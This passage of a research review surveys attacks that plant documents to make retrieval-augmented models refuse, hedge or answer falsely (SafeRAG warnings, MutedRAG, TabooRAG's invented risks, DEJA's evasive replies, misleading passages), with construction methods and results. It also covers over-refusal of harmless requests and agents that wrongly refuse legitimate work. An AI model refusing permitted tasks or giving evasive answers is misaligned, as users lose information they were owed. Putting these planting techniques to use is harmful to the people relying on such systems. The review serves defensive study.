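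The researchers collected Chinese news articles from August and September 2024. The DeepSeek model wrote a question about each article and picked out eight sentences that supported the answer. After checking these by hand, the researchers kept 100 questions and used a fixed template to write a warning for each. The warning repeats the question so that the retriever will select it. It condemns the evidence, tells the model to refuse, and says that any filter between the retriever and the model must leave the warning intact.

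In the main tests, the system gave the model two texts, one of them the warning. The researchers measured the retriever by

RA = ½ · [ recall of genuine texts + (1 − recall of planted texts) ]

A retriever that fetches everything, genuine and planted, scores 0.5. The replies were measured by how often a refusal phrase appeared and how well each reply let a judging model tell true statements about the news from altered ones.

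No retriever reliably kept the warning out, and DPR fetched it more often than the others. A filter that tests whether one text supports another did almost nothing to stop it. A compressor, which merges and shortens the retrieved texts, removed the warning, but in tests of other attacks it also removed details needed for the answer. The warning worked best when the researchers inserted it after the filter, where an outsider normally cannot add text.

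Of the eight models, the larger commercial ones did badly. The warning succeeded 84% of the time with GPT-4, 83% with GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek, and 72% with GPT-4o. It succeeded 43% of the time with Qwen 7B and never with Baichuan 13B or ChatGLM 6B. Liang and colleagues suggest that powerful models may be more sensitive to such attacks. The small models may also have resisted because they were worse at following the instruction to refuse. Testing the warning without that instruction would have helped to separate these explanations.

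GPT-4's 84% refusal rate may overstate the harm. GPT-4 scored 0.48 at telling true statements from altered ones, compared with 0.21 for DeepSeek. If 84% of GPT-4's replies had contained only a refusal, its score could hardly have exceeded 0.16, so many of the replies counted as refusals seem to have included an answer as well as the refusal phrase.

The false warning works better than the forbidden request against a newer model, GPT-5.2. Li and colleagues found that MutedRAG, which plants the forbidden request, blocked at most 6% of questions, while the false warning blocked between 9% and 88%, depending on the dataset.

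### Over-refusal without an attacker

Both attacks give the model instructions, so it is hard to tell how much its safety training contributes. Research on over-refusal shows this more clearly because it involves no attack. *OR-Bench* (2024) defines over-refusal as declining to help when a safe and plausible answer is possible, for example when someone asks about Harry Potter's criminal history.

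Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, traced one cause of refusing harmless requests to the examples used in safety training. Harmful requests usually contain some harmless wording, and the model learns to associate that wording with refusal too. The researchers removed only the harmful part of training requests, so that a request about breaking into an office filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 4% of these cleaned-up requests. After training on harmful requests alone, it refused all the cleaned-up ones. It still refused 71% when harmless examples made up most of the training objective, and 45% when the researchers also reworded the requests until they only loosely resembled the originals.

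The same can happen when the sensitive wording is in a document. In *COVER*, Sullutrone, Vigliermo and colleagues (2025) call this context-driven over-refusal and distinguish two forms. In one, the model mistakes a safe document for an unsafe one. In the other, the document contains disturbing material, but the model misjudges what the user wants to do with it. They studied the second form, using English translations of hadith (reports of the words and deeds of Muhammad) and of the Talmud. Scholars use both collections, which discuss warfare, punishment and personal conduct.

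A small model wrote three questions about each text, and a retriever fetched between 1 and 20 passages per question. The researchers kept only the sets of passages in which Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at least one. They then gave these passages to 13 models for eight tasks, with no system prompt, a short prompt asking for helpfulness, or a long prompt listing ethical rules. They counted only refusals on grounds of policy, ethics or safety, not replies saying that the passages lacked the answer.

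With one passage, models refused an average of 12% of the questions. This figure is somewhat inflated because it leaves out models that refused 3% or less overall. The researchers also drew five replies per prompt and counted the prompt as refused if any reply was a refusal. If the replies were independent, a refusal rate of about 2.5% per reply would produce 12%. The one-passage tests used only 131 sets of questions and passages.

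Refusals were more common in tasks other than question answering. Without a system prompt, Llama-2-7b refused 1% of the time when answering questions, 11% when summarising and 31% when translating. With the ethical rules in the system prompt, GPT-4o mini refused to translate 78% of the hadith passages, and Llama-3-8B, which had extracted keywords from every passage without the rules, refused every time. Phi-4 refused to translate nearly 60% of the hadith passages, but only when it had no system prompt. Adding safety instructions may therefore make refusals easier or harder to set off, depending on the model.

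Retrieving more passages generally reduced refusals, but having more flagged passages increased them. Sullutrone and colleagues suggest that harmless passages may hide the unsafe ones. A second benchmark, in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025), also found that refusals increased with the number of harmful passages. It paired harmless questions with varying mixtures of harmless and harmful passages. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53% of the questions and Qwen1.5-7B refused 5%. Llama's refusals increased by 20% to 25% when the same kind of mixture contained seven passages instead of three. Some of these refusals may have been justified, because in part of the test every passage was harmful and the prompt told the model to use only those passages.

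*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) found that even a safe model reading safe documents can produce unsafe text. But *SafeConstellations* (Maskey, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) reports that models still reject harmless tasks, such as translation or sentiment analysis, when the input contains harmful content.

The sensitive passages in these studies are source material or test items, not text written to silence a system. An attacker can choose the content, match it to the questions they want to block and present it as a request. Results for Llama-2-7b suggest that this makes a great difference. The model refused 1% of questions in COVER but between 58% and 97% under MutedRAG with one planted text per question. The experiments used different documents and counted refusals differently, but those differences probably don't explain such a wide gap. Sensitive subject matter alone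 seldom stops a model from answering a question. Refusals are more likely in tasks that process the whole document, such as translation, and Sullutrone and colleagues expect agents to be vulnerable too.

### If the warning were true

A model is arguably right to refuse when it reads a credible warning. If someone broke into the city's register and the city posted a notice that its records of fines were unreliable, an assistant that ignored the notice might tell the tenant about a fine that never existed. Training models to ignore every warning in a document would therefore cause other errors.

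The objection is a weak defense of refusals caused by MutedRAG. The model should not comply with a forbidden request in a document, but the tenant never made that request. If the model can tell the planted request from the tenant's question, it can ignore the request and answer the tenant.

A false warning is harder to handle because its truth depends on facts outside the prompt. The model would need to know who wrote it, since the city has authority over its register and the landlord does not. It would also need to consider what the writer could have known. The SafeRAG warning applies to every document retrieved alongside it, but someone writing a page in advance cannot know which documents those will be. Only a part of the system that had seen the retrieved documents could honestly issue such a warning, and the operator could put it in the instructions, where outsiders cannot write. A genuine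 notice in a document would more likely name particular records and give a reason that someone could check.

How much weight a warning deserves also depends on how common false ones are. Suppose the evidence is corrupt for 1% of questions, and a true warning accompanies half of those cases. Attackers plant false warnings for 1% of the questions with sound evidence. The chance that a given warning is true is then

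(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 34%

If the answer is right whenever the evidence is sound, it has a 66% chance of being right despite the warning. By the rule given earlier, the system should answer if a wrong answer is twice as bad as a refusal, but refuse if it is ten times as bad. Checking who wrote each warning would remove many of the false ones, and the system should then give the rest more weight.

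Even when a warning is credible, the assistant rarely needs to refuse outright. It could tell the tenant that the register lists a fine and that a notice disputes the register's accuracy, and name the source of each. She could then ask the city which is right. If the assistant refused, she would not learn about the fine or the dispute.

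## 2026: fabricated risks and evasive answers

The forbidden request in MutedRAG and the false warning in SafeRAG both came with an instruction, which a filter can look for. In 2026, Li and colleagues built TabooRAG, an attack that uses no instruction. It plants a document that describes an invented danger in answering the question, written like a news report, an encyclopedia entry or a legal notice. The attack relies on the model's safety training to make it refuse.

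The tenant's question about fines is harmless, but the landlord can make it look harmful, for example by publishing a page about an invented harassment case in which people used records of fines to threaten property owners. A model that treats the case as real may decline to repeat what is in the city's register.

### Two tests on a surrogate model

The attacker in TabooRAG has no contact with the target, so he prepares each document with his own models and plants it once. One model writes the document, a surrogate model answers the question with the document in its prompt, and a third model judges whether the surrogate refused. In the main experiments, GPT-5.2 was both writer and judge, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was the surrogate.

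The attacker does not know which genuine documents will appear beside his own, so the writer first makes up four competitors. Two contain an answer to the question, which may be false, and two cover the same topic without answering it. The search then repeats these steps:

1. The writer chooses a type of risk (physical harm, discrimination, or a breach of a law or rule) and writes about 100 words. The text opens with a paraphrase of the question and repeats its key terms to attract the retriever.
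2. For the rank test, an embedding model compares all five documents with the question. The new document passes if fewer than three competitors are more similar to the question, which puts it in the top three.
3. For the refusal test, the surrogate answers the question from all five documents. The new document passes if the judge labels the reply a refusal.
4. If the document fails either test, the writer learns why and tries again. It also sees its last two attempts and the names of the strategies that have failed on this question.

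The rank test comes first because it only compares vectors, while the refusal test needs a model's reply. Each question gets up to 20 attempts, and questions that fail get another 20 after the rest are finished.

The program keeps a library of strategies for the writer to use. When a document passes both tests, the program stores a one-sentence description of its strategy with a profile of the question: its topic, the kind of answer needed and a few general keywords. For each new question, the program shows the writer up to ten strategies that worked on questions with similar profiles. The library starts empty and is built only from results on the surrogate.

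Reusing strategies from the library raised the share of NQ questions for which the writer found a document that passed both tests from 73.5% to 98%, and cut the average number of attempts from 18.8 to 7.3. It also raised the attack success rate on GPT-5.2 from 46% to 76%. A fixed set of 20 strategies did almost as well as one that kept growing. Strategies that GPT-5.2 had collected on HotpotQA also raised the success rates of five weaker writers on NQ by 8 to 14 percentage points, so an attacker could use a library that someone else had built.

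TabooRAG used about 9 model calls and 17,000 tokens per question, compared with about 3,900 calls and 3.5 million tokens for the jamming search.

### Results on nine models

Li and colleagues took 200 questions from each of NQ, MS-MARCO and HotpotQA and tested nine models, from Llama-3-8B to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The system retrieved five documents. The table gives results for GPT-5.2. The first number in each cell is the percentage of questions for which the retriever fetched the planted document, and the second is the attack success rate.

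| Attack | NQ | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabooRAG | 82.4 / 76.3 | 70.6 / 68.5 | 100 / 94.5 |
| False warning | 36.1 / 25.0 | 16.3 / 8.5 | 100 / 87.7 |
| Jamming | 96.3 / 21.5 | 89.5 / 19.5 | 98.5 / 25.2 |
| MutedRAG | 94.4 / 5.6 | 81.7 / 2.0 | 100 / 4.6 |

Once a TabooRAG document reached GPT-5.2, the model refused 93% to 97% of the time (the second number divided by the first). Most of the attack's failures therefore occurred because the retriever didn't return the document. Adding a keyword search to the retriever raised the attack's success rate on all three datasets, presumably because the documents repeat the question's words.

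Across all 27 combinations of model and dataset, TabooRAG blocked an average of 66.2% of questions. When a classifier screened new documents for injected instructions, TabooRAG still averaged 62.1%, while the best earlier attack in each combination averaged 37.1%. The results were closer without screening. TabooRAG blocked the most questions in 17 combinations, but on HotpotQA the false warning blocked more with eight of the nine models.

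The rates for GPT-5.2 include only questions it answered without an attack. The published percentages imply that it answered only 108 of the 200 NQ questions, 153 from MS-MARCO and 65 from HotpotQA, so each HotpotQA question changes the rate by 1.5 percentage points. The attack raised the share of all HotpotQA questions that went unanswered from about two-thirds to 98.5%.

GPT-5.2 classified 508 of the 600 questions as far from any risky topic. Most of the others were searches from MS-MARCO, many of them about health. TabooRAG can succeed even when the right answer stays in the prompt. When the researchers added every genuine document that contained the answer, the attack's success rate on NQ was 77.8% with GPT-5.2 and at least 52% with every other model.

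It is less clear how convincing the invented risk has to be. The writer normally includes a recent date and names specific files or events. In a test with a filter for implausible documents, removing these details cut the success rate on GPT-5.2 from 75% to 11%, and the researchers conclude that the details are essential. The details clearly helped documents pass the filter, which stopped 85% of those without them, but they may have had much less effect on GPT-5.2. Of the 16 or so documents without details that got through, about 12 still caused a refusal, a proportion similar to that for the full documents.

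### What happened to the older attacks

MutedRAG is much less effective against newer models. On NQ, it blocked 75% of questions with Llama-3-8B, the oldest of the nine models, and at most 20% with any other. Model size does not explain the difference, since the rate was only 9% with Ministral-3-8B, a newer model of the same size.

Li and colleagues suggest that newer models are better at separating the user's instructions from those in documents. That can only be part of the explanation, because the false warning also contains an instruction, and it blocked 98% to 99% of HotpotQA questions with several of the same models. These models seem to ignore instructions unrelated to the question, such as a request to explain bomb-making, but still follow ones that concern the question and come with a reason. The false warning's blocking rates were low on NQ and MS-MARCO largely because the retriever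 seldom fetched it.

Jamming declined less steeply. It still blocked 49% of NQ questions with Ministral-3-8B and more than a fifth with each of the other newer models. But the jamming documents are sensitive to the wording of the system's prompt. With GPT-5.2, changing that wording cut the success rate from 21.5% to 9.3%.

Text in the style of *PoisonedRAG*, rewritten to cause refusals, appeared to have remained more effective, but that attack plants five documents. It worked mainly by displacing the genuine documents that contained the answer, and a model without that evidence is right to abstain. When the researchers added the genuine documents, the attack's success rate on NQ with GPT-5.2 fell from 43% to 3.7%.

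### Whether models share criteria for refusing

A document tested on one model can also work on another. Li and colleagues attribute this to what they call alignment homogeneity. Developers train their models to avoid similar risks, so a document that triggers one model's safety rules will often trigger another's.

The transfer results fit this explanation. On NQ, documents tested only on Llama-3-8B blocked 83.3% of questions with GPT-5.2, slightly more than the 77.6% they blocked with Llama-3-8B. The lowest rate for any pair of surrogate and target was 42%. Blockers from the original jamming search had blocked at most 19% of questions on a second model.

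However, GPT-5.2 had written those documents, and it was prompted to draw on its own safety mechanisms. The small model only selected among the documents. When Qwen3-32B wrote the documents and Llama-3-8B tested them, the success rate on GPT-5.2 was 62.0%. Averaged over nine surrogates, the rate fell from 74% with GPT-5.2 as the writer to 62% with Qwen3-32B. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed a similar drop, while the other seven targets changed little or became easier to block. GPT-5.2 may be unusually vulnerable to text it wrote, and 62% is the fairer measure of transfer. That is still more than three times the highest rate for jamming.

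The same questions tended to stop all nine models. The researchers took 330 questions for which the retriever had fetched the planted document and subtracted each model's average success rate, leaving only the differences between questions. One pattern, which ran in the same direction for all nine models, accounted for 37% of the remaining variation. If the models had failed independently, the largest pattern would have exceeded 15% only one time in twenty.

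Some combinations of question and planted document therefore block many models, while others block few. Shared safety rules could explain this, but so could the genuine passages, which were the same for all nine models. Many models may have been blocked together wherever those passages supported the answer weakly. The researchers checked that the vocabulary of the question and the planted document did not explain the pattern, but their check did not include the genuine passages.

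Their third piece of evidence comes from inside five open models. From requests that a model refused or answered, they calculated a direction v in its activations that points from answering toward refusing. For any prompt, they then took the activations h at the last token and computed

p = (h − h₀) · v

where h₀ is the average for requests that the model neither clearly refused nor clearly answered. They rescaled p for each model so that 0 marked the boundary between 300 harmless reference requests and 100 harmful ones. In Llama-3-8B, MutedRAG and the false warning also moved many prompts near or past this boundary. In the four newer models, prompts with the older attacks looked increasingly like harmless requests, but many prompts with TabooRAG documents still crossed it.

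These signals are weak evidence about the cause of the refusals. The researchers measured the activations without changing them, and the documents are full of words about danger and law, which could shift the signal whether or not the model refuses. The false warning also blocked nearly all HotpotQA questions on the four newer models even though its signal was mostly on the harmless side, so models can evidently refuse without crossing the boundary.

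The signal also gives little indication of why a model refused. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the internal features most strongly linked to several kinds of refusal. About 80% of the top features for safety refusals were also top features for refusing incomplete requests, and the overlap with those for refusing unsupported requests was about the same.

Other studies find that models differ more in how they respond to dangerous topics than in which topics they treat as dangerous. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), all the models refused more often on sensitive topics such as chemical risks, but OpenAI's o3 refused outright much more often than the others, while Claude models tended to give reasons. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal patterns are more consistent within a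 model family than across families. On a set of statements about demographic groups, successive generations of Llama models refused harmless requests at a raised rate, while the rate for Qwen models stayed low.

Models with similar accuracy can also differ in when they decline to answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared three small models that each answered 30% to 32% of questions correctly. When asked about events after its training data ended, Llama 3.2 declined to answer 475 of the 487 questions it did not get right. The other two models handled such questions differently.

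Perhaps models recognize roughly the same dangers but differ in how strong the signs of danger must be before they refuse. An attacker who invents a risk can make it as serious as he likes, so one document could work on models with different thresholds. This is a narrower claim than saying that models share refusal criteria, and it fits the evidence better. Researchers could test it by varying the severity of the invented risk.

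### Safety refusals worded as abstentions

TabooRAG's attack success rate counts every kind of refusal, including "I don't know". The system's prompt included an instruction to give that reply when the model could not find the answer, so the rate mixes safety refusals with abstentions.

To test whether "I don't know" replies were safety refusals, Li and colleagues took 212 cases in which the model had given that reply under attack. They removed only the instruction to use those words from the prompt and asked again. The model explicitly refused in 206 cases. The researchers conclude that most of the original replies were safety refusals worded as the prompt required.

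That conclusion goes a little too far, because an explicit refusal can also be an abstention. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked which tea brands are safe replied that it could not reliably name any from the documents. The test with added genuine documents rules out missing evidence as the main cause, but it does not show whether the models thought that answering would do harm or that the evidence had become unreliable.

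Another test gives little support to the idea that safety instructions drive the effect. When the researchers replaced the system's prompt with one that stresses safety, the attack's success rate rose on four of the nine models and fell on the other five, and the average stayed between 68% and 69%. They suggest that such prompts can strengthen the attack, and on Llama-3-8B the rate did rise, from 62% to 81%.

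TabooRAG's rates are therefore best read as the share of questions left unanswered for any reason. They do not measure how often safety training caused a refusal, but they are still useful for comparing attacks because the same rule applied to every attack.

The wording of a forced refusal also matters to users. The attack's success rates against GPT-5.2 correspond to about 248 forced refusals across the three datasets. If the 212 "I don't know" replies came from GPT-5.2, as their number in each dataset suggests, they made up about 85% of its forced refusals. The tenant would take such a reply to mean that the city has no record of a fine. An operator who watched for attacks by counting replies that mention safety would miss most of these refusals.

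### Answers that say nothing useful

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues designed DEJA, the attack in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, to produce soft failures, which are fluent replies that stay on topic but avoid committing to an answer. The tenant would know to look elsewhere if the system said "I don't know", but she may not realize she needs to after a vague reply that appears to answer her question.

To detect these replies, they had GPT-4.1 mini rate every reply from 1 to 5. The rating, called the Answer Utility Score, depends on whether the reply resolves the question, how specific its facts are and how much of it is padding.

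| Score | Type of reply |
|---|---|
| 5.0 | Specific and complete |
| 4.0 to 4.9 | Answers the question with some unnecessary material |
| 3.6 to 3.9 | Gives relevant background but omits important details |
| 2.0 to 3.5 | Soft failure |
| 1.0 to 1.9 | Refuses or reports insufficient information |

A DEJA document has three parts: the question, a passage that gets the document retrieved and introduces some doubt, and a final passage that makes the reply vague. A language model first picks one of six strategies to suit the question. The text may invent a conflict between sources, treat a fact as opinion or cite a procedure that restricts disclosure. It may also claim that the matter is too complex, that the records are incomplete or that the answer depends on the user's circumstances.

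The final passage then goes through an evolutionary search. The program starts with five versions and scores the reply that each one produces. With u as the utility score of the reply, a version's fitness is

F = 1 / (D + 0.01)

where D = |u − 3|, multiplied by 1.5 if u is above 3.5. A reply that scores 3.1 gives a fitness of about 9, and one that scores 2.5 gives about 2. A useful answer that scores 4 gives only 0.7. An outright refusal also has low fitness, which keeps the search away from replies that would reveal the attack.

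The program keeps the best versions and has a language model produce new ones from them. The model may make small edits, merge two versions, try a new angle or correct a fault the judge identified. The search stops when the score is within 0.1 of 3 or after ten generations. It took three to five generations on average, or two to three minutes per question on a server with eight graphics processors.

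The jamming search also worked by trial and error, but it changed random tokens. DEJA rewrites whole passages and keeps them readable, which may be why its documents transfer better.

### How well DEJA worked

The researchers used 100 questions each from NQ, HotpotQA and FiQA (personal finance questions), and excluded those without a useful answer before the attack. They let the system retrieve one extra document so the planted document did not displace a genuine one. The table shows the percentages of soft failures and refusals, in that order, for Llama-2-7b.

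| Attack | NQ | FiQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEJA | 92 / 1 | 98 / 0 | 80 / 14 |
| Injected instruction | 42 / 30 | 68 / 23 | 16 / 79 |
| Jamming | 39 / 33 | 76 / 14 | 27 / 38 |
| *PoisonedRAG*-style text | 65 / 6 | 81 / 5 | 29 / 39 |

The researchers had adapted the older attacks to aim for soft failures, which those attacks were not designed to cause. If the attacker only wants to deny the user a useful answer, both numbers count, and DEJA's advantage shrinks. On HotpotQA, the injected instruction prevented a useful answer for 95% of questions and DEJA for 94%. On the same dataset, the instruction did slightly better than DEJA with one of the other two models in the main tests and clearly better with the other. DEJA was ahead on NQ and FiQA. Its more consistent advantage is that the failures are harder to notice.

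Every attack caused more soft failures on FiQA than on any other dataset, and even the older methods caused them on more than two-thirds of the FiQA questions. Questions about personal finance often have no single factual answer, so a cautious reply is natural.

DEJA documents built on Llama-2-7b caused soft failures on 67% of NQ questions with GPT-4.1 mini, 71% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Building the documents on Claude 3.5 Haiku instead raised that model's rate only to 58%. The attack was also weaker against Qwen models. On HotpotQA, it caused soft failures on 41% of questions with Qwen3-4B and 44% with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 79% with Llama-3-8B. All three are small models with recent safety training, so the difference again suggests that model families respond differently to the same doubts.

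The score seems reasonably reliable. Four graduate students rated 50 replies from each dataset, and the soft-failure rates they found were within 2.5 percentage points of GPT-4.1 mini's. Other judging models disagreed more, and the rate on the same NQ replies ranged from 81% to 91% depending on the judge.

### Why refusal counts miss evasive replies

In one of the paper's examples, the system replied without an attack that the film *The Great Outdoors* takes place in Bass Lake, California. With the planted document, it named Bass Lake and two other lakes, said that the records conflicted and advised the user to consult several sources. GPT-4.1 mini scored this reply 2.8.

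A judge looking for refusals would probably count the reply as an answer, because it discusses the question and suggests places. A program that searches for the correct name would find it and mark the reply correct, even though the user still does not know where the film takes place.

The researchers ran a standard refusal classifier on DEJA's replies and found almost no refusals, but by their own score, up to 14% of replies on HotpotQA were outright refusals or reports of insufficient information. The classifier comes from research on jailbreaking, which usually tests whether a model complied with a harmful request, and it seems to have missed even ordinary abstentions.

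Attacks that aim for wrong answers can also produce evasive replies as a side effect. *PURPOSE* (2026) tested such an attack on MADAM-RAG, a defence in which several model agents debate the retrieved passages. Accuracy fell by at most 6 percentage points, but the attack made hedged replies more common. In 6 of 15 settings, the accuracy and the attack success rate added up to more than 100%, so some replies must have counted as both right and wrong, presumably because they contained both answers.

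A usefulness score does not show whether a reply's caution was justified. If two genuine records disagreed about the landlord's fine, a good reply would say so, but a judge might still mark it down for reaching no conclusion. The reply about Bass Lake instead fails because it presents three places as if they had similar support, when the genuine documents supported only one.

These experiments scored the usefulness of replies with and without the planted document, which shows whether the attack made replies worse. Judging whether a particular hedge was reasonable requires checking which documents support each claim.

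### Newer models and newer attacks

Three of the models that Li and colleagues tested are newer than GPT-5.2, and none resisted TabooRAG. The attack blocked 60% to 64% of questions with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, depending on the dataset, and 56% to 80% with the two Qwen3.5 models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better than DeepSeek-V3.2, but DeepSeek-V3.2 was the attack's surrogate, so the comparison is unfair to it. On average, TabooRAG blocked more questions with the Qwen3.5 models than with the older Qwen3-32B. The newest models DEJA was tested on are from 2025, and neither attack has results for the leading models of late 2026.

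*Voluntary Servitude* (November 2026) builds on TabooRAG and applies the same idea to agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Its attack uses safety claims to steer an agent toward the option the attacker wants, again without giving it a command. For example, a landlord could plant warnings about other flats to promote his own, and the agent would confidently recommend his to a tenant instead of refusing to answer.

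*Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) attacks a defence that updates its own rules after each incident. In the main test, an agent completed all 50 legitimate requests about memberships and invitations before the attack, but only 18 (36%) after one planted incident. In a second batch of runs it completed 52%, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but all ten runs in the main test included wrongful refusals. The poisoned defence still blocked all 60 attempts at prompt injection, so an operator who tested only for successful injections would have missed the problem.

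Telling a model to be careful may worsen attacks that use planted content to make agents refuse legitimate work. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026), prompts that put caution first made these attacks more effective, most of all against models that had been robust without such prompts.

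## 2025 and 2026: misleading evidence that removes abstention

Most attacks described so far aim to make a system refuse. But when no record mentions a fine, the landlord wants the system to answer with a confident "no" instead of abstaining. This suppressed abstention can be easy to cause, because models often answer on weak evidence even without an attack.

### Answering from documents that lack the answer

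Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, defined when retrieved documents are enough to answer a question. For a question Q and documents C, the context is sufficient if and only if there is some answer A′ such that

A′ is a plausible answer to Q given the information in C

A′ is "plausible" if it is the right kind of answer, such as a place when the question asks where someone was born. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory documents are insufficient. A′ need not be true, because the researchers wanted a test that works when nobody knows the right answer. Given this definition and one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels in 93% of 115 difficult cases.

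Under this definition, a system that answered only when the context was sufficient would suit the landlord whether or not a record exists. If there is no record, his advertisement supplies a plausible answer, so the documents count as sufficient and the system would repeat his claim. If the register lists a fine, his denial contradicts it. Unless something in the documents settles the conflict, they count as insufficient and the system would refuse.

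Joren and colleagues tested models on ordinary retrieved documents, with no attacker, and found that the models abstained less when given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 34% to 31%. Some of this decline is intended, since documents make more questions answerable. But all the models gave many wrong answers when the documents lacked the information needed to answer. The researchers suggest that simply having context may raise a model's confidence.

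Refusing every question with insufficient context would lose many correct answers, because the leading models of the time answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Some of these answers came from memory, and others were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. Joren and colleagues therefore trained a simple formula to predict errors from two signals, the sufficiency label and the model's own estimate that its answer was right. When models refused questions whose predicted risk was too high, the share of their remaining answers that were correct rose by 2% to 10%. However, an attacker can influence both signals with a planted page. The page can make the context look sufficient, and later experiments found that it can also keep the model's confidence high.

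### Defects that a careful reader could find

*RefusalBench* tests whether models detect defects in their evidence. Its single-passage test started with 100 questions that every leading model in the study answered correctly. Language models then introduced defects, using 176 techniques at three levels of severity. A competent model should still answer at the lowest level, but refuse and name the defect at the other two. A second test used several documents per question.

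No model did well on both tests. Claude Sonnet 4 did best with one passage, correctly refusing 73% of the time, but only 36% with several documents. DeepSeek-R1 did best with several documents, at 47%. The models refused more often than these figures show, because a refusal counted as correct only if it named the right defect, and models often cited missing information when the defect was something else.

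GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4% of the questions it should have refused, but it refused more than 60% of those it should have answered. This trade-off appeared across the models, with a correlation of −0.78 between the two error rates. Letting Claude reason for up to 4,096 extra tokens improved its refusals by less than one percentage point. Training on preferred and rejected replies helped more, improving refusals in every size of the open OLMo model, so the skill seems to be trainable.

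Every defect in the benchmark leaves some sign in the question or the documents, such as two conflicting figures or a missing name, so the benchmark does not test false passages that are consistent with everything around them.

### One altered name

Setiawan built GRAB-RAG, a benchmark released in August 2026, to compare missing evidence with false evidence. He took 500 questions each from NQ and HotpotQA and gave the models five passages per question, in four versions:

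| Condition | The five passages | Right decision |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | Passages that support the right answer, repeated to fill all five places | Answer |
| Degraded | Three places with supporting passages, two with irrelevant ones | Answer |
| Missing | Five irrelevant passages | Abstain |
| Misleading | One supporting passage with the answer replaced by a false one, and four irrelevant passages | Abstain |

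The retriever had ranked the irrelevant passages highly, but they did not contain the answer. To make the misleading passages, a program replaced the answer with another name, date or number of the same type. For example, it changed the singer of a song from Tami Lynn to Anne Archer. The program found a usable replacement for 202 NQ questions and 330 HotpotQA questions. Setiawan checked 200 of the altered passages by hand and judged that 13% no longer made sense. Excluding those did not weaken the main result.

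He tested three small models, Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Every reply had to include a decision to answer or abstain, made under one of five policies. The first prompt said nothing about when to abstain. The second told the model to abstain if the context did not contain enough information. The third told it to reason step by step about whether the context was sufficient. The last two policies added a check against the model's memory. The table gives percentages averaged over the three models and two datasets.

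| Policy | Questions answered with a misleading passage | False abstention, supportive passages | False abstention, degraded passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 58.2 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Abstain if information is insufficient | 41.6 | 0.0 | 8.7 |
| Reason about sufficiency first | 37.8 | 5.3 | 11.5 |
| Compare the answer with memory | 13.3 | 49.8 | 55.7 |
| Compare the passages with memory | 14.0 | 31.0 | 51.4 |

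The 0.0 in the second row is automatic, because only questions answered correctly in that condition count.

Under the second policy, no model answered more than 1% of the questions in either dataset when the evidence was missing. When one misleading passage replaced an irrelevant one, the models answered 41.6% on average. Of these answers, 63% repeated the planted name and only 3% were correct. The true share of repetitions may be higher, because replies that gave only part of the planted name, such as the surname, would have been counted as other wrong answers.

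According to Setiawan, this happens because the model is prompted to judge whether the evidence is sufficient, not whether it is true. The altered passage contains as much information as the original, so a model that followed the instruction perfectly would answer. Reasoning about sufficiency before answering helps little for the same reason.

### What the models could have noticed

None of the other four passages contradicted the planted name, so a person who knew nothing about the song would also have answered "Anne Archer". The models could have detected the error only from memory, and without documents they answered just 12% of these questions correctly. GRAB-RAG therefore shows that an instruction to abstain gives little protection against false evidence, but it does not show that the models ignored available signs of the error.

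Under the second policy, the models answered 63% of the misleading questions in NQ but only 20% in HotpotQA. Setiawan suggests that changing a name in HotpotQA makes the passage look odd because it breaks the chain of facts behind the question. But HotpotQA questions need two documents, and the misleading version contained only one, with its answer changed. A model that noticed the other was missing would have abstained for lack of evidence, without detecting anything false. If this happened, the NQ figure is the better estimate of how often these models answer when a false passage appears complete.

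Larger models retain more facts from training, so they might detect more of the false answers. But this would not help with a question about a particular landlord, because few models would have retained any facts about him.

### Checking the documents against memory

The last two policies ask the model each question twice, once with the passages and once without. If the model abstains without the passages, or answers but rates its confidence below 50 out of 100, the system keeps the decision it made with the passages. Otherwise, the system runs a conflict check.

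The first check compares the wording of the two answers and abstains if they differ too much. The second uses a separate model trained to detect contradictions. It compares each passage with the answer from memory and abstains if any passage contradicts that answer.

Both checks reduced answers based on misleading passages, but they also removed many good answers. Compared with the prompt alone, the first check cut answers by 68% when a passage was misleading and by 58% when the passages were supportive, so it mostly made the models answer less and did little to separate true passages from false ones. The second check was more selective, cutting answers by 66% and 31% in the same two cases.

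The main problem is that the models gave wrong answers from memory with high confidence. Without passages, few of their answers were right, but their average stated confidence was 91 out of 100. When a true passage conflicted with a false answer from memory, the system abstained. The opposite failure occurred when a planted passage contained the same false answer as the model's memory, because neither check found a conflict. When the model responded that it did not know, the checks had nothing to compare. Phi-4-mini gave this response for 95% of HotpotQA questions, and its answer rate there hardly changed.

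Setiawan repeated the second check on Llama and NQ with the right answer in place of the model's guess, to isolate the effect of incorrect memories. False abstention with supportive passages fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, and the model still answered only 6.9% of the misleading questions. A real system would not have the right answer to compare with, but the result shows that most false abstentions with supportive passages came from the model's incorrect memories. With degraded passages, false abstention fell only from 64% to 58%. He suggests that the contradiction model also treats some irrelevant passages as contradictions.

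Suppose attackers plant a misleading passage for one question in a hundred, and the model could answer all the others correctly. By a rough calculation, the second check would prevent about 28 answers based on planted text and cause about 3,070 false abstentions in 10,000 questions. It would be worth using only if a wrong answer were more than a hundred times as bad as a false abstention. Setiawan presents the checks as diagnostic tests, not as defences ready for use.

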